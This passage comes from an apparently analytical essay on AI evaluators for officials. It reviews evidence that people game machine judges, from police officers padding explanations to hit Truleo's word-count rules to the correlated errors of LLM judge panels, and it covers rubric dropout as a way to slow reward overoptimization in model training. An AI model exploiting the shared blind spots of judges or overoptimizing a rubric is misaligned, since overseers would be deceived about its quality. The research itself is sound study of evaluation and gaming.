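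Most of this looks like gaming. The word list was public and investors used it, so the companies were right about the machines. Companies that were about to raise money cut negative words more, and those at high risk of lawsuits cut them less, as the model of faking costs would predict. Companies also had less bad news to report as they recovered from the financial crisis, but the result held when the researchers accounted for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives. Negative words also became less useful for predicting share returns after 2011, possibly because of the gaming, although such patterns often weaken once researchers publish them.

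One modest but real improvement was that companies with more machine readers laid out their tables and numbers so that software could extract them more easily. Leaders would probably welcome the same change in officials' files, as long as they didn't mistake a tidy file for good conduct.

Executives also seem to have adapted their speech. On calls with investors from 2010 to 2016, voice-analysis software rated managers as more positive if their companies had more machine readers, even after the researchers allowed for unexpectedly good or bad earnings. Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid words that algorithms might pick up. Officials could adapt their speech in the same ways if their meetings went into an AI evaluator's file.

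Of the three studies of how people respond to machine judges, this one comes closest to an official's career, because companies report every quarter and can lose a lot of money if a report is received badly. But the algorithms were judging companies, and no manager's promotion depended directly on the result. The study also measured only what companies said, so it can't show whether they neglected their business to polish their reports. The researchers didn't assign machine readers at random either, though the timing of the changes makes it unlikely that something else caused them all.

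### Job applicants who expect an AI judge

The companies could look up which words would count against them, but job applicants often know only that an AI will assess them. That knowledge alone can change how they present themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applying for jobs, for college places or to join a pool of research participants. People who expected an AI assessor generally described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human.

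In one experiment, participants rated how analytically they approached tasks, on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.42 when nobody mentioned an assessment, 5.60 when people expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. People adjusted for the human too, but less than half as much. At least four days later, the researchers asked the same people again and switched some of them to the other kind of assessor, and their answers shifted accordingly. If an employer had accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would have passed with an AI assessor but not with a human one.

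Participants behaved this way because they thought an AI would value analytical traits. The researchers tested this explanation by trying to change that belief. People competing for a place in a research pool ranked eight traits by how well each described them. Beforehand, some of those who expected an algorithm to judge them had to write down a reason it might also be able to focus on emotion and intuition. This group ranked analytical traits even lower than people who expected a human judge did. What leaders tell officials about an evaluator could therefore strongly affect how officials present themselves to it.

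The participants were trying to game the assessment, but they had to guess what the AI rewarded, because nobody had told them and they had received no scores to learn from. A wrong guess wouldn't raise their scores, but it would still give the assessor a distorted picture. A county head who believed that a machine rewarded only figures might leave out the hours spent comforting a bereaved family, which could be the best thing they did all year. The participants showed little sign of improvement, because they changed how they described themselves and presumably not what they could do.

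When participants in the seven-point experiment expected an AI evaluator, they also put less emphasis on creativity, effort, and ethical and social considerations. The researchers treated these results as exploratory. If officials reacted the same way, an AI evaluator might get less evidence of the qualities that numerical indicators already miss.

University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) found that people present themselves differently when they expect an AI to assess them. Most of the shifts were small, so De Bellis's summary of the research, "We become what we believe AI wants to see," overstates the results. In a pilot study of 278 freelancers applying for real work as an event planner, those who expected an AI rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 for being analytical, compared with 4.02 for those who expected a human, but the researchers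 couldn't guarantee that the two groups were comparable. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when people heard that an AI would do the early screening and a human would make the final decision. China's requirement that government models stay in a "supportive" role might therefore reduce this kind of distortion among officials without ending it.

In several of the studies, participants only imagined applying for something, and even the real prizes, such as a place in the research pool, were minor compared with a career. They also took part only once or twice and didn't find out whether their approach had worked. Officials judged every year could correct a mistaken belief about the evaluator, which would make their records less distorted in some ways but also make the officials better at gaming. Hardly anyone in these studies went on to do a job, so the researchers couldn't compare people's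 descriptions of themselves with their later work.

### Captions written for ChatGPT

For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers in November 2024 to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. They told about half that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the rest that a person would. Both groups had the same criteria (interesting, effortful and accurate) and the same reward, a dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph.

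| | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
| Average time per caption (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from human graders (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

ChatGPT and three graduate students graded all the captions, whichever judge the writers expected. The two kinds of grader seem to disagree about which group of writers did better, but much of the disagreement comes from length, because both gave higher grades to longer captions. When Almog and colleagues compared captions of the same length, both kinds of grader rated the work of people who expected ChatGPT to judge them 12% to 21% of a standard deviation lower.

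If the workers were trying to game ChatGPT, they did it badly, since ChatGPT gave them lower grades than it gave people who weren't writing for it. They may have misjudged what both ChatGPT and the human graders rewarded. Workers wrote longer captions for ChatGPT than for human graders, although an extra 100 characters raised ChatGPT's grade by only about half a point and the human graders' by a full point. The researchers suspect that workers expected human graders to prefer short, polished captions.

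The workers may also have cared less about impressing a machine. Those judged by a human said a high score made them happier, with an average rating of 4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.09 among those judged by ChatGPT. If officials feel the same way, an AI evaluator could weaken their motivation even if none of them tried to game it.

Pasting, which the researchers used as a sign of outside help, is harder to classify. The human graders gave pasted captions higher grades, which explains why they rated the ChatGPT group slightly higher overall. An employer who only wanted good captions might count this as an improvement, but leaders who used reports to judge an official's own ability would learn less from reports written with outside help. The extra pasting doesn't explain the ChatGPT group's lower quality, however, because ChatGPT preferred the other group's work among both pasted and unpasted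 captions.

Asking people directly revealed little outside help. Only 13 of the 208 workers said they had used a tool like ChatGPT, even though the researchers had assured them that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. When the researchers offered a dollar for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their captions as AI-written, 29 said it would. Officials would probably be even less willing to admit using such help if they thought the answer could hurt their careers.

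Leaders might accept some loss of quality because AI grading is cheap. Grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67, plus a day of one researcher's time to write and run the program. The three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total. A single human grader would have cost about 185 times as much as ChatGPT. An official's file takes far longer to read than a caption, so the savings per official could be much larger.

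The workers could earn at most $20 in bonuses, and the job took a little over an hour. Bonuses depended on how their captions ranked against other people's, so the workers probably couldn't learn from their results during the job. A caption also has no consequences beyond the text, whereas a false report about a dike can leave a village unprotected. Police officers whose work an AI scores are a closer match, because they face the same evaluator for months and deal with real people.

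The workers, like the job applicants, changed their behavior before they had any feedback from the evaluator. Officials might do the same as soon as their leaders announced that an AI would read their files. Even the first year's scores would then be hard to interpret, because officials would have written those files for the AI, whereas they wrote the older files used to test it before they knew it would read them. Leaders could make a better comparison by having the AI score several years of old files too, and by checking whether officials' writing changed at the announcement while audit results and complaints stayed the same.

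## Police officers scored by AI

The closest test so far of AI judging serving officials comes from American police departments. Most large departments put body cameras on their officers, but supervisors watch very little of the footage. Ian Adams, a former police officer who now studies policing at the University of South Carolina, told the crime analyst Jeff Asher in *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams* that reviewing an hour of video properly takes at least an hour. A busy sergeant who has to check five videos a week probably won't choose long ones, such as a six-hour standoff.

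Truleo, an American company, sells software that reviews all of a police agency's body-camera footage. The company counted 30 police agencies as customers in September 2024, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024).

### How Truleo turns speech into a rating

The software transcribes the audio from each recording and analyzes the language. In Police Magazine's *My Technology Can…Automate Body-Worn Camera Reviews*, Chris Sansone, a Truleo employee and former police lieutenant, lists what counts as professional: empathy, gratitude, questions, explanations, and formal address such as "sir" or "ma'am". The software also gives each recording a risk score, based on things like arrests, pursuits, force and profanity, so that supervisors can look at the riskiest first.

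Officers can open a dashboard at the start of a shift and see how they did the day before. Adams told Asher that officers get a high grade for explaining plenty and a low one for threats, profanity or insults. Ordinary competent talk gets a grade in between.

The Denver Post's *Aurora police to use AI to review body camera footage* describes software that interprets what officers say as well as looking for keywords. But at least one of its rules is closer to a simple count. Adams told NHPR that officers get points for professionalism if they use more than 25 words to explain something. "I stopped you because you were doing fifty in a thirty zone" is a good explanation, but at 12 words it might earn no points. An officer who added 14 unnecessary words about road safety could earn them.

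Truleo is therefore much narrower than the AI evaluator leaders might want. It rates how officers talk, and a transcript may reveal little about whether they had good grounds for a stop. A sarcastic "sir" probably looks the same as a sincere one. Transcripts can also include the wrong voices. In Heber, Utah, a different product, which drafts police reports from body-camera audio, wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because it had picked up dialogue from a Disney film playing in the background.

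### The trials in Aurora and Richland County

*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports two randomized trials, one in the police department of Aurora, Colorado, and one in the sheriff's office of Richland County, South Carolina. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans in advance so that they couldn't quietly change them to suit the results. The Aurora trial covered 220 officers from July to December 2023, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. A promotional summary from Stirm Group puts the number of Richland deputies at 180.

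The researchers randomly split the officers into three groups. The first carried on as usual, the second saw their own Truleo ratings, and the third received feedback from supervisors who had been given the ratings.

In Aurora, incidents of profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57%. It is hard to tell how many residents would have noticed, because a fall from 7 incidents per 1,000 encounters to 3 would also be 57%. In Richland County, highly professional interactions became 82% more common, according to Stirm Group. Adams remembered the increase as about 80% more explanatory language, which suggests that longer explanations accounted for much of it.

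Officers who saw their own ratings had a larger rise in high grades, while feedback through a supervisor did more to reduce bad language. These results may favor showing scores to officers to encourage excellence and to their supervisors to deter misconduct. However, some of the rise in high grades could be gaming, because seeing your own ratings every day is the quickest way to learn what the software rates highly.

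Adams and colleagues point out that Aurora was under a consent decree, a legally binding agreement to reform, while Richland County had no such outside supervision. Aurora's 2021 decree covers matters such as the use of force and the collection of data on police stops. An independent monitor reports publicly to the court on the city's progress, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Aurora consent decree to improve policing and protect public safety* (2021). Officers under this scrutiny may care most about avoiding a recorded insult, whereas Richland's deputies had less to fear and could aim for praise.

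That explanation is plausible, but the trials can't test it. The researchers randomized officers, not consent decrees, and had only one agency of each kind. Aurora's officers may have used more bad language to begin with, which would have left more room for it to fall.

### When the rating is also the result

The main results in both agencies are Truleo's own ratings. Randomization should have made the groups otherwise alike, so Truleo probably caused the change in ratings, but this doesn't show what officers did differently. The same software rated every group, and officers who got feedback had a chance to learn what it rewarded.

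In terms of the earlier model of effort and faking, faking here means phrasing that earns points without any better treatment of the public. A trial that measures only the score observes the sum of the two effects:

change in score = w × (change in real effort) + v × (change in faking)

Three very different changes in conduct would produce the same result with the values used earlier for a broad evaluator (w = 0.8 and v = 0.5).

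| Change in real effort | Change in faking | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 0 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| −0.25 | +1.2 | +0.4 |

A trial with ten times as many officers would measure the 0.4 more precisely but still wouldn't show which row is true. Finding that out would require a measure that effort and faking affect differently.

Some officers were faking, and told the researchers that they were deliberately playing by Truleo's rules. Adams told NHPR, "So what?", and wondered whether it matters that an officer has had no change of heart. It may not matter much for police manners, because a driver who gets a clear reason for the stop is better off even if the officer gives it only to get a better score.

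Some evidence also links explanations to calmer encounters. Researchers led by Jennifer Eberhardt of Stanford University used AI to analyze nearly 600 traffic stops in Oakland, California. Their model could predict from roughly the first 45 words an officer spoke whether the stop would end with the driver handcuffed, searched or arrested. Stops were more likely to escalate when officers began with orders rather than reasons. But the Oakland officers weren't earning points for giving reasons, so those who gave them may have been calmer people, or dealing with easier drivers. An impatient officer who recites a reason to earn points might not get the same result.

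The fall in bad language in Aurora is easier to trust than the rise in high grades in Richland County. An officer can pad an explanation to get a higher grade, but the main ways to avoid being flagged for insults are to stop insulting people or to keep the insults off the recording. Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) note in *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* that how much of a stop the Los Angeles footage covers depends partly on when officers switch their cameras on. Researchers could look for insults being kept off the recording by checking whether officers with Truleo recorded fewer minutes per encounter than officers without it.

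### Force and complaints in Arizona

*AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports a trial in two small Arizona departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande. The trial randomly assigned officers to work with or without Truleo for six months. It compared the two groups' Truleo professionalism ratings, as well as their use of force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations. The two departments had just under 100 officers between them, according to *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, an Arnold Ventures interview with the lead researcher, Michael White.

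Officers with Truleo were more likely to earn high professionalism ratings in both departments, but the differences weren't statistically significant. This result is weaker than the one from Richland, but the trial had so few officers that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some of the analyses that pooled the two departments, but those results were sensitive to corrections for multiple comparisons. Researchers make these corrections because a study that tests many outcomes will probably find something by luck. If Truleo had no effect at all and the researchers ran six independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

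1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

The fall in force is therefore encouraging but uncertain. It is still more relevant to gaming than a large rise in ratings would be, because saying "sir" more often doesn't directly change how often an officer uses force. If force fell while the ratings barely moved, officers may have become calmer in ways Truleo didn't measure. But force is an imperfect check, because departments usually depend on officers to report it.

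Complaints are harder for officers to control because they come from the public. But they are rare, and a resident might not complain about an unlawful search if the officer was polite. The researchers do not mention any effect on complaints in their summary of the Arizona results.

AI could also assess what residents say on the recordings. The plan for the Arizona research included Truleo's measures of residents' gratitude and noncompliance, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Process and Outcome Evaluation of Automated Body-Worn Camera Review Technology*. Officers can decide to say "thank you" more often, but they have less control over whether residents say it.

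Asking officers whether they have improved would be a poor substitute for any of these measures. In another experiment, Adams's team tested software that drafts police reports. About half of the officers who used it said it saved them time, but their records showed no time savings.

### How well AI ratings match human observers

No published study seems to have compared Truleo's ratings with those of trained human observers. The closest evidence concerns TrustStat, a Polis Solutions product that analyzes video as well as audio. *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (Dolly, 2026), a report written partly by people from Polis, compared TrustStat with 66 human raters: 30 community members, 23 university teachers and graduate students, and 13 police supervisors.

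The raters watched ten Dallas police videos and answered 18 questions, each on a seven-point scale, about whether the officer was fair, respectful and willing to listen. Median totals ranged from 90.5 to 93 in the three human groups, and TrustStat's was 89.5. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The method made this apparent agreement likely. TrustStat's original scores ran from −0.02 to 0.26, so the researchers stretched them to fit the range of the human scores. Any set of ratings, however poor, would then have fallen within the human range. The statistical test also compared overall scores, not ratings of each video, so a tool that scored the rudest officer highest and the politest lowest might have passed.

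TrustStat and the human raters gave similar scores to most videos, but they differed on two in which a resident was in distress. One showed an intoxicated person lying on a sidewalk. TrustStat gave the officer 17.2 out of 21 for letting the person participate, though the person had said little or nothing. Each human group gave an average of about 11.4. Dolly suggests that the software may be more sensitive to signs of involvement than people are, but it may just have been wrong. The researchers excluded traffic stops and any video involving force, so the test left out many of the encounters a police chief would most want to judge.

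*Artificial intelligence in police research* tests agreement better, because it compared TrustStat with trained human coders on the same clips. The footage came from an earlier randomized trial of de-escalation training in Virginia Beach. The human coders had looked for specific behaviors, while TrustStat gave broader ratings. The table shows how strongly the two sets of scores correlated.

| What human coders saw | TrustStat: respect | TrustStat: calm | TrustStat: tone |
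|---|---|---|---|
| Officer repeated commands | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.37 |
| Officer showed empathy | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Officer tried to start a conversation | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Even in the strongest of these correlations, the two measures share only about 14% of their variation. Oddly, TrustStat's clarity rating rose when officers gave more commands and fell when the coders saw more empathy. An officer who tried to raise that rating might end up giving more commands and showing less empathy.

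The human coders' results and TrustStat's ratings both showed that the training had helped, but on different measures. The coders found that trained officers were more likely to start a personal conversation and less likely to repeat commands. TrustStat's ratings showed no significant effect on its equivalents of those behaviors, but were higher for trained officers on respect, calm and tone. A rough measure can be good enough to evaluate training, because many of its errors average out over hundreds of clips, but those errors would matter much more in a decision about one officer.

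Polis also designed the training, so its software might have favored the manner its trainers taught. Nobody outside the company can check, because Polis refused to explain how TrustStat calculates its scores, citing trade secrets. Like the students in the law-exam studies, the officers in both studies had no reason to please an AI when they made the recordings.

Human observers may not agree on a standard for the AI to match. Golazizian and colleagues had people rate respect in Los Angeles traffic stops on a five-point scale. Some raters had worked in law enforcement, some had been arrested or imprisoned, and others had neither background. Ratings of officers differed significantly between these groups, by roughly half a point, but not by the raters' age, gender or race. Only five raters had a police background and only two had been arrested or imprisoned, so the difference could partly reflect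 a few individuals' tastes. Dolly found no significant difference between community members and police supervisors.

If the groups differ, someone has to decide whose view of respect counts. An autocratic leadership would presumably choose raters who shared its view, and a high score would then mean that an officer had pleased the leadership, regardless of what drivers thought.

Legal questions offer a firmer standard than manners, because an officer can't make a stop lawful by being polite. Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, used AI to analyze footage from New York, where a court-appointed monitor oversees reforms to police stops. Their models correctly distinguished lower-level encounters from stops that legally require reasonable suspicion about 72% to 91% of the time, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's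 *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities*. But these models analyze language too, so officers might learn to avoid the phrases that identify an encounter as a stop.

### Objections and canceled contracts

Adams was surprised by how willing officers were to let an AI judge them. Some had misgivings, but others liked its impartiality.

Seattle's police union learned from news reports that the department was trying Truleo, and its president, Mike Solan, accused the department of spying on officers. He told NHPR that he didn't oppose the software itself, but that the union should be able to negotiate how the department used it. The department canceled its contract in early 2023. Axios' *Seattle police stop using AI system to analyze bodycam footage* (2023) reported that critics also worried about government surveillance, since the cameras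 record many civilians who are not suspected of a crime.

Carter, in *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny*, reported that civil libertarians and police accountability advocates questioned the program's cancellation. The cancellation came weeks after a camera accidentally recorded a union official laughing and joking after another officer killed a young woman.

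Aurora's use of Truleo was also contentious. Art Acevedo, the interim police chief who introduced it, used to work for the company. In CBS News's *Aurora Police Department getting new AI system to review bodycam footage*, he said the city saw no conflict because discussions had begun before he arrived. The city council approved a $250,000 contract, and the Colorado branch of the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the plan over privacy and surveillance concerns, according to Denver7's *ACLU Colorado opposes AI review of Aurora PD body camera video*.

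Aurora let the one-year contract end in March 2024, and the published accounts don't make clear why. The trial results became public only months later, so the decision doesn't show that the city judged the improvement not worth the money.

### How police departments differ from an autocracy's bureaucracy

American police officers can resist an AI evaluator in ways that officials under an autocracy usually can't. Their unions can object publicly, and city councils and police chiefs can end the contract. County officials in China who disliked their province's evaluator would have little chance of getting rid of it. This could make gaming more common in an autocracy, because officials who can't challenge an evaluator they think is unfair may see no alternative to gaming it.

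Courts, reporters and civil liberties groups also provide evidence about the police that police chiefs don't control. Even so, *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* (Heydari, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), an assessment of Truleo's risks to civil liberties, raises concerns about police departments' sole control of the footage and calls for independent tests of the software's claimed benefits. Leaders who controlled the evaluator, the records and the courts could avoid such tests more easily, and might not discover that their officials were gaming the scores.

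A body camera records the resident as well as the officer, and a supervisor who doubts a rating can watch the video. By contrast, officials write much of a county head's file themselves, and there may be no recording to compare it with. Most of a traffic stop is also talk, so better phrasing can be a real improvement in an officer's work, while it is a much smaller part of running a county well.

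Officers in the police trials may have had less incentive to game their ratings than a county head would. Truleo's ratings served mainly as feedback, and officers would presumably study its rules more closely if their promotions depended on the ratings. But the officers got their ratings within about a day, so they could learn the rules much faster than an official who is rated once a year.

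## Whether hiding or varying the evaluator reduces gaming

The police officers knew which software was rating them, and some learned its rules and adjusted their behavior to fit. Leaders could make that harder by keeping officials unsure of who or what will judge them, or by which criteria. The best evidence that this can work comes from human evaluators, whom an AI evaluator would replace.

### Pleasing a known evaluator

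When nobody can count what a civil servant achieves, a supervisor usually judges the work subjectively, which gives the civil servant a reason to please the supervisor. Economists use the term influence activities for effort spent pleasing a particular evaluator instead of serving the organization. Some are productive, such as working harder on tasks the evaluator cares about. Others, such as flattery or collecting the evaluator's children from school, help only the evaluator.

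In 2017 and 2018, Alain de Janvry and four colleagues ran the experiment reported in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*. According to the paper's 2021 draft, the experiment covered all 3,785 graduates whom two Chinese provinces then employed on two-year contracts as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships. About 40% of such graduates in these provinces later get permanent posts, which require a satisfactory evaluation.

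Each graduate had two supervisors, a Party leader and an administrative leader, who both assigned work. The researchers randomly picked one of the two as the evaluator, whose opinion alone would count. Two-thirds of the graduates were in the "revealed" scheme and learned at the start of the year which supervisor it was. The other third were in the "masked" scheme and learned only that a draw at the end of the year would decide. The researchers didn't tell the supervisors in either scheme who the evaluators were.

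In the revealed scheme, evaluators rated the graduates 0.24 standard deviations higher than the other supervisors did. The evaluators were chosen at random, so they shouldn't have been more generous than the others. Most of them didn't know they were the evaluator until they had finished their ratings, and the gap was almost the same among them. The most likely explanation is therefore the graduates' behavior. In the masked scheme, there was no such gap.

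Colleagues, whose opinions did not count, also rated the masked graduates higher, at 5.34 out of 7 compared with 5.12, according to VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022). This suggests that the graduates were not simply flattering both supervisors. They also earned about 2.3% more. Basic pay was fixed, so the difference came from bonuses, which in some posts depended on things like night shifts. Masked nurses earned about 6% more, worth nearly six extra night shifts a month, though that estimate is imprecise because it covers only 193 nurses.

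The researchers lost 24.5% of the graduates before the final survey, mostly because a graduate or a supervisor had moved to another post. Losses were no higher in the masked scheme, so they probably don't explain the results. But both supervisors' ratings were available for only 1,940 graduates, so the comparison between supervisors covers about half the original group.

### What an AI evaluator would remove

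The researchers explain the results with a simple model in which each supervisor's rating is:

rating = X + x + α·u

Here X is work that both supervisors value, x is work that only this supervisor sees or values, and u is favors and flattery, which raise the rating by α per unit. If graduates know which supervisor will evaluate them, everything they aim at that supervisor counts. If the evaluator will be drawn at random, anything aimed at one supervisor has a 50% chance of being wasted, while X counts either way. Graduates with limited time therefore spend more of it on X.

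Officials should gain much less from courting an AI evaluator than a human one, because an AI has no children for them to pick up and no use for a bribe. It also has no hometown to share with them. Human evaluators gave higher ratings to graduates from their own hometown in the revealed scheme, where graduates knew who would rate them, but not in the masked scheme, where they didn't. The researchers conclude that the favoritism came mainly from graduates cultivating a supervisor they had something in common with. Officials could still court the people who run the AI.

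An AI evaluator would still reward officials for moving effort toward the tasks it can see. Graduates who knew who their evaluator was improved more in the areas that evaluator considered important, and officials who know that an AI reads their files could likewise concentrate on what goes into the files. This kind of influence is also better documented than favors, and it is the only kind mentioned in the abstract of the version published in 2023. The evidence for favors is more indirect. For example, about 15% of graduates overall named relations with their supervisors as the hardest part of the job, and hiding the evaluator's identity lowered that share by 3 percentage points.

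The table gives a worked example of the model with invented numbers. A graduate has 1.5 units of time, α is 0.8, each unit of favors costs the graduate 0.2, and the two kinds of work cost X²/2 and x²/2. The last two rows extend the model to a pair of AI evaluators by setting α to zero.

| Evaluator | Known in advance? | Work both value (X) | Work only one values (x) | Favors (u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
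| Person | yes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Person | no | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| AI | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| AI | no | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

Replacing a known human evaluator with a known AI raises X almost as much as hiding the person's identity does. But the official then spends half their time on things that only this AI scores highly, and with an AI these may be worthless, such as a particular style of prose. Hiding which AI will judge shifts a third of that time to X.

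Hiding which evaluator will judge helps only if the work that all the possible evaluators reward is useful. That seems to have been true in the townships, since colleagues noticed the improvement. Two language models might both reward something less useful. Żatuchin's reanalysis found that models share a preference for AI-written text, so an official could use an AI assistant to score well with any of them without knowing which would judge.

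### How different AI evaluators are

A leadership could draw one model at random from several or have them all vote. Either method depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose that two evaluators each have a chance p of missing a forged file, and that the correlation between their errors is ρ. Then:

chance that both miss it = p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

If two evaluators each miss a forgery 20% of the time, both miss it 4% of the time when their errors are unrelated and about 13% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

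In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a correlation of 0.56 among the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each model picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but when the models erred, they often erred together.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into a number of independent judges:

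effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three leading models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, made by prompting five small open models in two ways each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with nine somewhat older models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and the formula implies that adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02%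 if their errors had been independent.

The nine models' majority vote was also barely better than the best single model on one dataset (72.0% compared with 71.8%) and clearly worse on two others. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since each of the three most similar pairs contained models from two different companies. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would amount to 4.0 to 5.8 effective judges on the same questions.

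Some of these errors are matters of opinion, because Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed. But even on questions where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

Adding weaker models to a panel makes it more independent, but not always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three leading models alone. The mixed panel did better on a set of questions about safe answers, where the leading models were less accurate. It was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the leading models.

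Nobody in these studies was trying to fool the judges, and gaming would probably make the problem worse. A panel of models should stop an official from exploiting one model's quirks, but not the weaknesses that the models share, and officials who kept looking for ways to raise their scores would eventually find those. Unanimous approval of a file might then mean only that the official who wrote it had found a shared weakness.

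Choosing at random between an AI evaluator and a human inspector might come closer to the township experiment, because people and models seem to differ more in what they like. In the experiment that Żatuchin reanalyzed, people chose GPT-4's product descriptions far less often than the models did. An official who might face either evaluator would have less reason to rely on AI-written prose or on taking the inspector to dinner. No study seems to have tested this with officials.

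### Uncertain weights

A leadership with only one evaluator can still vary what it rewards. The idea goes back to at least 1830, when the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when hiding or varying the evaluator is a good idea. In the paper's model, a principal wants an agent to do two tasks, and only the agent knows which is easier for it. If pay is a weighted sum of the two results with known weights, the agent can exploit this by neglecting the harder task. Ederer, Holden and Meyer prove that offering a choice of such formulas doesn't solve the problem, because at least one type of agent will pick the formula that suits its easier task.

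The principal can write two formulas, each giving more weight to a different task, and toss a coin between them after the work is done. Suppose a county head has ten days to divide between dikes and schools, each day earns 10 points on dikes or 8 on schools, and a coin toss will decide which of the two counts. Spending all ten days on dikes earns 100 points or nothing, an average of 50. Spending four days on dikes and six on schools earns 40 or 48, an average of 44. A cautious county head gives up 6 points on average to avoid the risk of getting nothing, so the schools get some attention.

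In the example, the method fails if the county head doesn't mind risk, because he or she will still spend every day on dikes. Ederer and colleagues prove that known weights are better in that case, when the agent has no private knowledge, and when the principal doesn't care enough about balance. In the last two cases, the principal has to pay for the risk that the coin toss adds and gets too little benefit from it. Ederer and colleagues compare only weighted sums. In theory, a more complicated formula with no coin toss could produce the same effort at lower cost, but it would be hard to design and explain.

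A government that controls officials' careers rather than their pay can't easily compensate them for risk. An autocracy might not try, since officials who dislike the arrangement may have nowhere else to go, but capable people could still choose not to join.

The model also assumes that both tasks are real work. If officials can fake the evidence for each, a cautious official has as much reason to fake both evenly as to work on both evenly. Uncertainty about the weights should therefore reduce neglect, such as ignoring the factories downstream of a monitoring station, more than it reduces forgery.

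### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on AI models in training. The researchers trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to answer medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers against a rubric, and at each training step the researchers left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria. It scored all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores were comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, applied the full rubrics to questions that weren't in the training data.

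Hiding criteria slowed overoptimization but did not stop it. On science questions, the reference judge's score for the largest model peaked at about the same level whether or not the researchers hid criteria. It then fell by 21.5 points when they used the whole rubric and by 16.4 points when they hid half of it, so about three-quarters of the decline remained. The table gives the largest model's average scores late in training.

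| Criteria hidden | Reference score, medicine | Reference score, science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Hiding 60% of the criteria in medicine lowered the score to 27.7%, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained to describe a good answer. Hiding half of the criteria in medicine did not help the smallest model. Almost every setting had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

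Randomly hiding criteria works less well when they overlap. If three criteria all reward a tidy summary and each independently has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time, so a tidy summary usually still earns something. When Yang and colleagues grouped criteria with similar wording and hid each group as a unit, the reference scores rose by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. A rubric for officials' conduct with separate items for minutes, summaries and filing would probably need the same grouping.

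It is less clear that scoring on a random subset of the criteria would work on people. A model in training learns from each score it gets, so a trick that raises the score only some of the time is harder to learn. But officials who can read the whole rubric know that the trick exists. If a random half of the criteria will count, every criterion loses half its expected value, so the trick is still worth as much relative to honest work.

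The remaining difference is risk. Suppose a county head can earn 4 points either by using a template to meet a single criterion or by doing four separate jobs well to meet four 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both approaches earn 2 points on average. The template earns either 4 points or nothing, while the four jobs earn between 1 and 3 points seven times in eight. A cautious county head would prefer the four jobs, for the same reason they would divide their time between dikes and schools. But if one template satisfied all four criteria, it would be just as safe as the real work.

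### Surprise inspections

Leaders can also keep the date of an appraisal secret. Suning county had companies take on outside shareholders with tiny stakes just as its appraisal came due, which would have been harder if the county had not known the date.

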